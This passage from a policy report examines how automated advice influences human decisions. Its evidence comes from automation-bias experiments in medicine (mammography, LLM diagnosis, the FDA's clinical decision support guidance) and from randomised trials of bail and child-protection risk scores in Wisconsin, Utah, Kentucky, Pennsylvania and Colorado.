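Workload is the most familiar explanation for over-reliance, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, an influential review, gives attention the central role, and earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti summarise found more reliance when people were overloaded or advice was hard to check. But the experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) found that neither interruptions nor harder tasks affected over-reliance. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that time pressure increased reliance in some studies and reduced it in others.

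Users tend to trust a more accurate tool more, so they check it less and its remaining errors become harder to catch. First impressions also affect reliance. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while people who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. A trial in a tool's first week might therefore give a different result from a trial a year later, even if the software stays the same.

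The evidence on accountability is also mixed. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in recruitment, summarises flight experiments in which making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on professional pilots. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. A legal duty to sign each decision can impose accountability without making the signer feel accountable.

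Researchers have tested several remedies directly:

| Remedy | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Less reliance on wrong advice than with explanations, but participants liked it less | Romeo and Conti |
| Training about both kinds of error | Commission errors fell from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6, with no effect on omission errors | Skitka |
| An order to verify, a "Verify" prompt on the screen, or a second crew member | No significant effect on either kind of error | Skitka |
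| Explaining the advice | Reduces over-reliance if checking the advice is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it | *Trusting the Tool* |

None of the interventions Skitka tested, including training and a second reader, reduced errors of omission. This is a problem for offices that use pattern detectors, since those two safeguards are among the ones they would be most likely to propose.

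Making people decide first has the best support. It also produces a record of their first judgement, which Colorado's Standard 1 accepts and which is needed to calculate the weight of advice. But deciding first also changes the influence being measured. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw the AI's suggestion before forming a view were more likely to go along with its errors. People who decide first can instead become anchored on their own answer. If a visa office recorded first judgements in a trial and then went back to showing the flag when the file opens, the trial would probably understate the flag's influence on officers in ordinary work.

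### The same accuracy with different influence

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) discuss an experiment that shows how much a tool's influence can vary even when it looks the same. The experiment used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. People's accuracy was 55% alone and 69% with the AI when judging whether hotel reviews were fake, and 81% alone and 90% with the AI when identifying birds.

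If the groups were otherwise alike and chance is ignored, these figures set minimums for the AI's influence. In the hotel review task, accuracy rose by 14 points, so the AI must have changed at least 14% of the answers. Participants would have scored 73% if they had always followed the AI, so they must have departed from it at least 4% of the time. In the bird task, the AI changed at least 9% of the answers, and participants departed from it at least 17% of the time. The true figures could be much higher, since these are net changes.

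The AI's accuracy and screen were the same for both tasks, so a provider could not have predicted this difference from them. A provider therefore can't assume that visa officers will ignore its software just because they have the final say, nor can a critic assume that they will always follow it.

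## Medical decision support and the clinician's independent review

US law exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. The software does not need to have little influence on decisions to qualify. Congress created this exemption in 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Developers of exempt software do not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it.

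### The four criteria

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains the four criteria that exempt software must meet:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
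- It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- Its purpose includes enabling the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The first two criteria describe what the software does, and anyone with the specification can check them. Software that analyzes a mammogram fails the first criterion, but software that analyzes the radiologist's written report may pass. FDA interprets the third as covering software meant to "enhance, inform and/or influence" a decision, provided it does not replace or direct the professional's judgement. The EU's exemption for preparatory tasks, by contrast, cannot cover a specific recommendation about a case.

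The fourth criterion is meant to keep that influence safe. It relies on doctors reviewing the advice and catching it when it is bad. But the statute refers to the software's intended purpose, so a tool can meet the criterion before anyone has watched a doctor use it. FDA recommends that the software or its label describe the intended users, the inputs, how the developer built and tested the algorithm, and the results of clinical studies. It also recommends that the output alert the doctor to missing or unexpected patient data. It adds that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases.

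In one of the agency's examples, a tool reads a patient's records, including the latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases, and the doctor has time to consider the list. The tool still fails the fourth criterion because the doctor can't tell which inputs it considered, whether the patients in the training data resemble her own, or which variables mattered most. An inspector could find these faults from the screen and the label. If the developer supplied the missing information, the tool could qualify even if no doctor read it.

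Makers of exempt software also do not have to report injuries as device makers do, so evidence of bad decisions may never reach the agency. The statute allows the government to end the exemption, after notice and a comment period, for software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But the government would first need evidence of that risk, which nobody is required to collect while the software is exempt.

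### The 2026 revision

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency's commissioner wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. They call it unusual for the agency to make such changes without asking for public comment.

In the guidance, FDA still considers that a specific diagnosis or treatment directive fails the third criterion, whereas a list of options can meet it, even if ranked. But the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against a tool that gives one recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. For example, a tool may recommend a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and past treatment. The developer has to judge in advance when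 only one option is appropriate, and a doctor who sees one antibiotic may not realise that another was reasonable.

The revision also moved the limit on time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary. The agency now reasons that a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Software that detects sepsis and sounds an alarm therefore remains a device. The first version of the revised guidance kept some of the old wording, as National Law Review pointed out, and the agency removed it on 29 January. Covington adds that the agency has not clarified when a decision counts as time-critical.

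FDA bases this limit on automation bias, which it believes increases when people must act urgently, and cites a 2004 conference paper. Later experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. Software for unhurried decisions can still qualify for the exemption, on the assumption that doctors with enough time can review its advice well. Several experiments have tested doctors in roughly those conditions.

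### Biased predictions with explanations

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is unreliable (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023). They recruited 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. Each clinician assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

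The clinicians reviewed two of the cases without AI, to establish a baseline, and six with a model's predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased the model for three of those six, for example by making it predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map on the chest X-ray marking the areas that had affected the prediction. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

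| Model and explanation | Change in accuracy from the baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference small enough to be due to chance, even though the heat maps made the model's fault visible to clinicians. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

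This is a serious problem for the idea that showing the basis for a prediction is enough, but it does not directly test the US exemption. A tool that analyses X-rays is a device anyway, and a heat map contains much less than the plain-language account the agency recommends. The study also had other limits, according to the medical news site MDedge, including that it was a web survey and its participants were younger than average. Clinicians might check more carefully when a real patient's treatment depends on the answer.

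### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. Its suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which established its credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

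| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every radiologist in the study could examine the whole image, yet even the very experienced ones rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The study had no unaided readings, so the 60-point gap among inexperienced readers is between their accuracy with correct suggestions and their accuracy with wrong ones. Part of the gap may exist because correct suggestions improved their accuracy.

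*Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that these figures don't apply directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and was wrong so often. A real product with fewer errors would mislead readers less often overall, although people also tend to check a tool less when it is more accurate.

Other evidence suggests that experience can protect doctors more fully. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which were false alarms. On the scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each group had only 30 readings, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune, but it suggests that a tool can strongly influence some doctors without affecting others.

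A newer pilot study used a commercial mammography tool that marks suspicious areas and scores them. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Yan Chen's team had 10 readers interpret 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with the tool. The tool had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. On those, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that their eyes also settled on the images slightly less often, at 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

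However, the readers overruled some of the tool's false alarms. They correctly cleared 39% of the normal mammograms it had marked as suspicious, compared with 21% when reading without it. Low scores next to the marks may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram where the marks had scores of 35% or lower, only two readers raised a false alarm, compared with six when reading alone.

The researchers chose cases on which the tool was often wrong, so these figures cannot be used to estimate how many cancers it would cause radiologists to miss in routine screening. But the missed cancers point to a gap in the fourth criterion. A doctor can review the basis for a recommendation only if the tool makes one, so the criterion does not protect a patient whose cancer the tool missed.

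### Erroneous advice from language models

Language models that work from written case descriptions are closer to the kind of software the exemption covers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as ordinary references. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

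The doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. The doctors did not have to use the advice, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of them consulted it. Both groups had AI, so the trial, like the mammogram study, compares good advice with partly bad advice. It does not show how the doctors would have done without AI.

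*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a good way to separate the effect of wrong advice from mistakes that doctors would have made anyway. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened and generated diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors could see the diagnoses in only a random selection of consultations.

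When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% where the doctor could not, after adjustment. About two-thirds of the agreement would therefore have occurred anyway, much as the Wisconsin judge often agreed with a bail recommendation without seeing it. The remaining 17 points are a plausible sign of over-reliance but could be due to chance (P = 0.09). Overall, the doctors did better with the assistant, listing the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, against 62.3% without it. However, the comparison group had no other reference sources, and one author is affiliated with the manufacturer.

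*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing independent review. Its tool, CORA, searches guidelines and textbooks for relevant passages, answers a medical question and cites the passages it used. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers. Before they could keep or change each of their own answers, they had to judge whether every passage CORA cited supported its answer, a review that the fourth criterion makes possible but does not require.

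Across 736 decisions, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, raising accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They therefore changed at least 18% of their answers, which is more than the net gain of 11.8 points shows.

Reviewing the citations usually protected doctors from CORA's wrong answers when they found the citations unconvincing. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had started with the right answer, doctors who saw no support in the citations kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%), while those who thought at least one passage supported CORA kept theirs in 8 of 23 (35%). For the second group, looking at the evidence made a wrong answer more persuasive. A passage can discuss the right disease or drug without establishing the answer.

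Relying on the citations was still reasonable on average, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors saw support and on 66% of the others. The figures for wrong answers come from only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also did not vary the quality of the citations at random, so doctors who already doubted their first answer may have been more willing both to find a passage convincing and to switch. A randomised comparison of good, merely relevant and missing citations would settle this.

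Evidence from radiology also casts doubt on the US preference for lists of options over single answers. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from images and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw a language model's output as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

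When both the model's leading diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, the radiologists' answers matched that diagnosis in 80.0% of cases with the list, 30.6% with the single diagnosis and 30.4% with the reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options may look complete, so doctors stop considering others. The three versions of the model didn't make all the same mistakes, which may account for some of the gap. Even so, a list of options does not reliably leave doctors freer to judge for themselves than a single answer does.

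Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning had the best overall accuracy, 12.2 points above the group without AI. But they followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only an answer, so it is unclear how much the reasoning helped them catch errors. The researchers also note that a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so a doctor who carefully checks the reasoning may not be reviewing the real basis for the recommendation.

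### A score that allocates radiologists' attention

The tools in these experiments mostly propose an answer, but a component can also change a diagnosis by changing how closely doctors look. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to this standard double reading or to a process in which an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

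Kristina Lång's team at Lund University published the detection results in 2025 and the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026:

| Outcome | With the AI score | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
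| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. They are an important check on this kind of tool because a cancer that one radiologist missed after a low score would often appear among them. The researchers planned to test whether the AI process raised the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with the AI process, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial ruled out an increase as large as 20% but did not establish that the rate had fallen.

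The AI process found 29% more cancers at screening while reducing readings by 44%. Some of the additional cancers were early and non-invasive and might never have caused harm, so the benefit may be smaller than the increase in detection. But sensitivity improved without loss of specificity, and interval cancers showed no sign of increasing, as they would have if the score had directed attention away from women who needed it. The component strongly influenced who got a diagnosis, and on this evidence its influence was beneficial.

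An auditor who measured only the recall rate could easily have missed that influence. The rate rose by just 0.2 percentage points, or about 2 women in 1,000. An office that tolerated five changed decisions per 1,000 might call this narrow if it looked only at the average effect. But cancers are so rare in screening that finding 1.4 more per 1,000 was a large increase. The auditor would also have had no obvious agreement rate to calculate, because sending an examination to one reader is not the same as recommending that the reader find it normal.

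The trial's result cannot be credited to the allocation of readers alone, because the radiologists could also see the score and the system's marks on suspicious areas. A third group, in which the score determined the number of readers but was hidden from them, would have isolated the effect of allocation. The same design would suit a visa office whose software sends files to different queues, since officers may be reacting to the queue's name as well as to the time they have.

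These results are a reason not to treat a large influence as a fault in itself. A law could reasonably use material influence to decide which tools need strong evidence, and allow a tool like this one because it has that evidence. Gathering such evidence can require a large, long trial. This one had over 105,000 participants and about two years of follow-up.

### Skills after exposure to AI

Randomly withholding a tool's output is usually the best way to measure its influence, but the result depends on how using the tool has already changed people's performance. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined this in a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to mark possible growths on live colonoscopy video. They compared how often experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in the three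 months before the tool was introduced and the three months after.

Before the tool arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, the date of the examination determined whether they used it. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) to 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they did without it, and was 25.3% in the 734 they did with it.

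One explanation is that the doctors had come to depend on the marks and searched less carefully without them. But the study was observational, so the patients before and after may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 compared with 795, and tired or hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas. The study is a good reason to take loss of skill seriously, but it does not prove that using AI caused the doctors to lose skill.

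The figures still illustrate a problem for any comparison with and without a tool. An auditor who arrived after the tool and compared the two sets of colonoscopies would find a rate 2.9 points higher with it. An auditor with the earlier records would find that the rate with the tool was 3.1 points lower than before it arrived. Either difference could be chance, but both could also be real. The first concerns what would happen if the centres switched the tool off today, which would not restore the doctors' earlier habits, and the second concerns what has changed since the centres adopted it.

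The same ambiguity affects the definition of narrow influence. Suppose a visa office has used a fraud flag for a year and then hides it on a random half of its files. If officers have stopped looking for signs of fraud themselves, the trial may show a large influence that the flag didn't have in its first week. If they have instead learned what the tool tends to flag and now refuse those applicants even when the flag is hidden, the trial may show almost no influence, even though the tool has changed how they decide every case. To distinguish these effects, the office would need decisions from before it installed the tool, or from comparable officers who had never used it.

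## Risk scores in bail hearings and child protection

Most of the doctors in the medical experiments knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Courts and child protection agencies in the United States have tested risk scores on real decisions, in some places by showing the score in a random half of cases and hiding it in the rest.

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a promise to return to court or to require a deposit first, known as cash bail. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, child protection staff decide whether to investigate the family. In both settings, software condenses past records into a score and people make the decision. Such scores would probably not qualify for the EU's Article 6(3) exemption, which excludes profiling, but the methods used to measure their influence could also be applied to a tool that does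 qualify.

### Dane County's randomised trial

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the formula tested in the Wisconsin trial, where a bail recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 points. It is a narrow function that uses a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A local set of rules then turns these results into a recommendation.

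*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the court a printout only for even-numbered cases. Since nobody could choose a case's number to suit the person arrested, the two groups should differ only by chance. If decisions differ by more than chance would explain, the printout must be the cause.

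Random withholding is a much stronger method than comparing decisions before and after a tool arrives. At about the time the tool arrived in Dane County, the county was also speeding up its hearings and sending text reminders of court dates. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) warn in the trial's interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, that such reforms would make a before-and-after comparison hard to interpret.

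The bail rate barely changed among the trial's 1,891 first arrests, but Greiner and colleagues found effects in opposite directions when they separated a larger set of 2,262 cases, which included repeat arrests, by score. With the printout, people who scored 2 for the risk of a new arrest were more likely to avoid cash bail, and people who scored 4, 5 or 6 were less likely to.

The effect on some people was large. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, a summary of the final results, report the decisions for people who scored 5:

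| Decision for people with a score of 5 | Printout hidden | Printout shown |
|---|---|---|
| No cash bail | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

Thirteen more people in every 100 with this score had to find money to get out of jail.

Ben-Michael and colleagues published enough detail to estimate how many decisions the printout changed. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the court imposed it in 43% of cases with the printout hidden and 52% with it shown. When the PSA recommended release without cash bail, the court imposed cash bail in 15% of cases with the printout hidden and 11% with it shown. Weighted by the number of cases of each kind, and ignoring chance, these differences mean that the printout changed at least 5% of decisions. The share was 5% if the printout never changed a decision to go against the PSA's recommendation. Otherwise,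 it could have been as high as about half, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in these percentages.

The official's account was a poor guide to how much the printout influenced him. Commissioner Jason Hanson, who conducted the vast majority of the hearings, said he paid little attention to the flag for violent crime. Yet among people with the flag, 15% fewer avoided cash bail when he had the printout than when he didn't. Greiner and colleagues suggest that he may have reacted to something else on the page, such as a long criminal history laid out clearly. That would fit both his account and the data, but the printout would still have influenced his decisions.

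### Whether the decisions improved

To find out whether a score improves bail decisions, researchers have to count errors, but they can observe only some of them. They can see when police rearrest someone the court released without cash bail, but not when the court imposes cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem because the decision determines which outcomes are known.

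Random withholding gets around part of the problem. The share of people who would stay out of trouble if released should be about the same in both groups, so that unknown share cancels when researchers compare the two. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the change in the error rate then depends only on people the court released:

change in error rate = change in share released and rearrested − change in share released and not rearrested

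In the Dane County data, 22.4% of all people were released without cash bail and then rearrested when the commissioner had no printout, compared with 21.3% when the commissioner had one. The share released without cash bail and not rearrested was 52.4% without the printout and 53.1% with it. The error rate was therefore just under 2 points lower with the printout, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with this many cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement. They also found that the recommendations alone would have done worse than the commissioner at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mostly because following them would have meant imposing cash bail on more people who didn't need it.

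The printout also didn't change what happened after the hearings. In the final results, the rearrest rate was 28% with the printout and 27% without it, and the number of days people spent in jail didn't change significantly either. Danser and colleagues think the scores may have been poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people. They also estimate that the choice of bail affected the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested, so even perfect scores could have achieved little.

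Hanson had told the researchers he would be "astonished" if the tool had no effect on these outcomes. His surprise would be understandable, because the tool did change his decisions. A law about influence on decisions should count those changes even if crime stays the same, because a person who can't raise $500 stays in jail whether or not crime changes.

### What random withholding can miss

In a trial that shows an official the scores in half the cases, the official can learn to predict them in the other half, much as visa officers learn what a fraud flag tends to pick out. The trial may therefore understate the tool's influence. Hanson said that he got better at guessing what a hidden printout would have contained as he became familiar with the PSA.

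Repeat arrests make it easier for an official to guess the contents of a withheld printout. Someone arrested twice in Dane County could have the printout at the first hearing but not the second, where the commissioner might remember it. Imai and colleagues avoided this by analysing only first arrests. A trial can also assign people instead of hearings, so that each person stays in the same group after a new arrest. Neither approach stops an official from learning how the formula works in general.

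The effect measured in the Dane County trial also includes any changes the lawyers made to their arguments because of the score. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer received copies of the printout, and Hanson would ask the prosecutor to justify a request that departed from it. This combined effect is the right measure for Dane County, but it may not apply to a court where only the judge sees the score.

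Another weak point in the analysis of errors is its assumption that the printout can affect a person's later behaviour only through the bail decision. According to the interim report, Hanson usually mentioned the printout when he announced his decision, although Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the trial as single-blind, meaning that the person arrested doesn't know which group the case is in. Hearing about the printout probably changed few people's behaviour, and it can't affect the finding that the printout changed bail decisions, because the decision came first.

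Even a perfect trial leaves uncertainty about whether a recommendation influenced an individual decision. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County records to simulate how an experiment's design affects the influence it measures. In its model, a judge either keeps a default decision or adopts the recommendation. When a judge has seen the recommendation and the decision matches it, the records don't show whether the judge adopted it or had the same default, so a person contesting a particular bail decision could not settle the question from the trial's data.

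### The same formula in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial of the PSA with 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges made the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing. They had the charges, a police officer's short sworn statement and any criminal history they looked up themselves. For a random group of people, they also had the PSA.

| | Dane County | Utah |
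|---|---|---|
| No cash bail, score hidden | 74.8% | 18.3% |
| No cash bail, score shown | 74.4% | 23.6% |
| Agreement with the recommendation, score hidden | 69.9% | 42.3% |
| Agreement with the recommendation, score shown | 75.5% | 48.3% |

Agreement rose by about 6 points in both Dane County and Utah. The share of people who avoided cash bail barely changed in Dane County but rose by 5.3 points in Utah, far more than chance would explain.

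The difference comes from how the judges decided without the score. Utah judges were much harsher than the PSA, and in more than half of all cases they imposed cash bail on someone the PSA would have recommended for release. When the score changed their decisions, the change was nearly always towards release. In Dane County the commissioner was sometimes harsher than the PSA and sometimes more lenient, so the changes cancelled out.

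The comparison between Dane County and Utah is an imperfect test of one component in two places. The PSA's formula for the scores is the same everywhere, but each state or county writes its own rules for turning scores into recommendations. The people arrested and the information available to judges also differed. Even so, a trial in Dane County alone would have given a company selling the PSA the wrong idea of the tool's average effect in Utah.

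### Kentucky's new default

Before June 2011, Kentucky judges could consult risk scores, but in many decisions they did not have to. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) explains that House Bill 463 then required judges to consider the scores. The bill also made release without a financial bond the default for people with low or moderate scores, and judges had to give a reason if they departed from it.

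The Intercept (2020) summarises law professor Megan Stevenson's study of the reform. In the months that followed the change, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, and by more among people with low or moderate risk scores. By the start of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said.

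Judges also departed from the default unevenly. Albright found that the gap between Black and white defendants widened after the reform, partly because judges in counties with a larger white population followed the recommendations more often, and partly because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. A single statewide override rate would hide both patterns.

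Kentucky did not randomly keep anyone under the old rules, so this evidence is weaker than a trial's. The 13-point rise came so soon after the reform that it is hard to explain any other way. The decline is harder to interpret because much else can change in four years, including the judges and the kinds of cases they hear. Still, it is a good reason to distrust measurements of a tool's influence taken in its first few months. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, conclude that the effects of such tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

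The reform also combined several changes. Judges had to look at the score, they faced a new default, and they had to explain any departure from it. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of these changes.

### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

A score threshold can isolate the effect of a label or default without hiding any information. Suppose a court's rules label people with up to 13 points "moderate" risk and recommend their release, but label people with 14 points "high" risk and don't recommend it. Someone with 13 points and someone with 14 have nearly the same record. If judges release 60% of people with 13 points and 45% of people with 14, something has caused the release rate to drop by 15 percentage points.

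Part of that drop may reflect the extra point on the risk score. If the release rate falls by about 2 percentage points at each of the other steps, such as from 11 to 12, the label and its recommendation account for roughly 13 of the 15 percentage points. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. An auditor can apply it to old records, which helps when an agency refuses to withhold a tool's output.

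The comparison works only if nothing else changes at the threshold. If people with 14 points also get a different judge, the drop includes the effect of the judge. The comparison also fails if staff can adjust the inputs to keep someone above or below the threshold, because the people on either side are then no longer alike.

Its main limitation is that it covers only people near the threshold. The tool may also affect someone with 3 points or someone with 25, but neither is close enough to the threshold to be included. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) contrasts such studies with its own randomised trial, which could measure effects across the whole range of scores.

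The comparison also misses any influence that the two sides share. Suppose that without the tool, judges would release 50% of people with either 13 or 14 points, but once they see the scores, they release 70% of both groups. The tool has changed at least 20 decisions in every 100, yet the release rate doesn't drop at the threshold. So although a large drop is good evidence that a label influences decisions, the absence of a drop can't establish that the tool's influence is narrow.

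### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score for its child protection hotline in August 2016. The tool draws on public records about everyone named in a report. It estimates how likely each child is to be placed outside their home or reported again, and shows the call worker the highest result as a score from 1 to 20. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in". The worker then needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

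*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the change, excluding those the law required the county to investigate. Workers investigated about 45% of reports in both periods, probably because the county investigates as many families as its staff can handle. But among reports that met the threshold for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%, with a sharp increase in the month the tool arrived. Workers investigated fewer reports with low and moderate scores.

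The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history could look as though it had none. Most of the scores on workers' screens were right or nearly right, but some were far off. No agency could ethically show staff wrong scores about children in danger as an experiment, so the fault provided rare evidence of how staff respond to them.

In the first of two comparisons, De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether workers treated reports with similar displayed scores differently when the correct score was higher. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated nearly 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. They had evidently found other signs of risk. This comparison shows that workers used more than the score, but it does not measure how much the score influenced them.

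The second comparison comes closer to measuring influence. For reports that should have had the mandatory label, the researchers checked whether a lower displayed score made an investigation less likely. It made almost no difference. Even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low, workers investigated about as often as when it was correct.

This is hard to reconcile with the rise from 58% to 71%. If the number on the screen caused that rise, reports with a wrongly low number should have stayed nearer to 58%. One possible explanation is that workers had learned from other cases which kinds of family history raised the score, and looked for them even when the score was low. Another is that workers could see for themselves the long histories of many affected families. Families with long histories were more exposed to the fault because a query can only replace a record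 with a zero if the record exists. The largest errors were also rare, so the figures for them are less certain.

Workers responded differently to scores that were too high. Below the top of the range, they investigated these families about as often as families who had correctly received the same score, as they would if they took the score at face value. At the top, they were somewhat more sceptical, investigating 57% of the reports that had the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 66% of all reports with that label. Some of those families may have been investigated only because of the fault, but nobody knows how many, because there was no group of similar reports without a score.

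These workers did much better than the students in the flight simulator at noticing what their tool had missed. They heard the caller's account, could look up the original records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who start after the tool is introduced would be as good at catching its errors. If not, the tool's influence could grow as experienced workers leave, even if the software doesn't change.

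### A randomised trial in child protection

Grimon and Mills tested a similar tool in one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022. It also scored each child from 1 to 20, here for the risk of removal to foster care within two years. But it had no mandatory label, and teams of about five social workers made the decisions, which had to be unanimous. Each team heard the full report about the child before a member opened the tool, which showed the scores for a random half of households and hid them for the rest.

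The trial covered 4,681 children. A household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again, which avoided the problem of repeat cases in Dane County. Teams didn't have to use the tool, but their notes included the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

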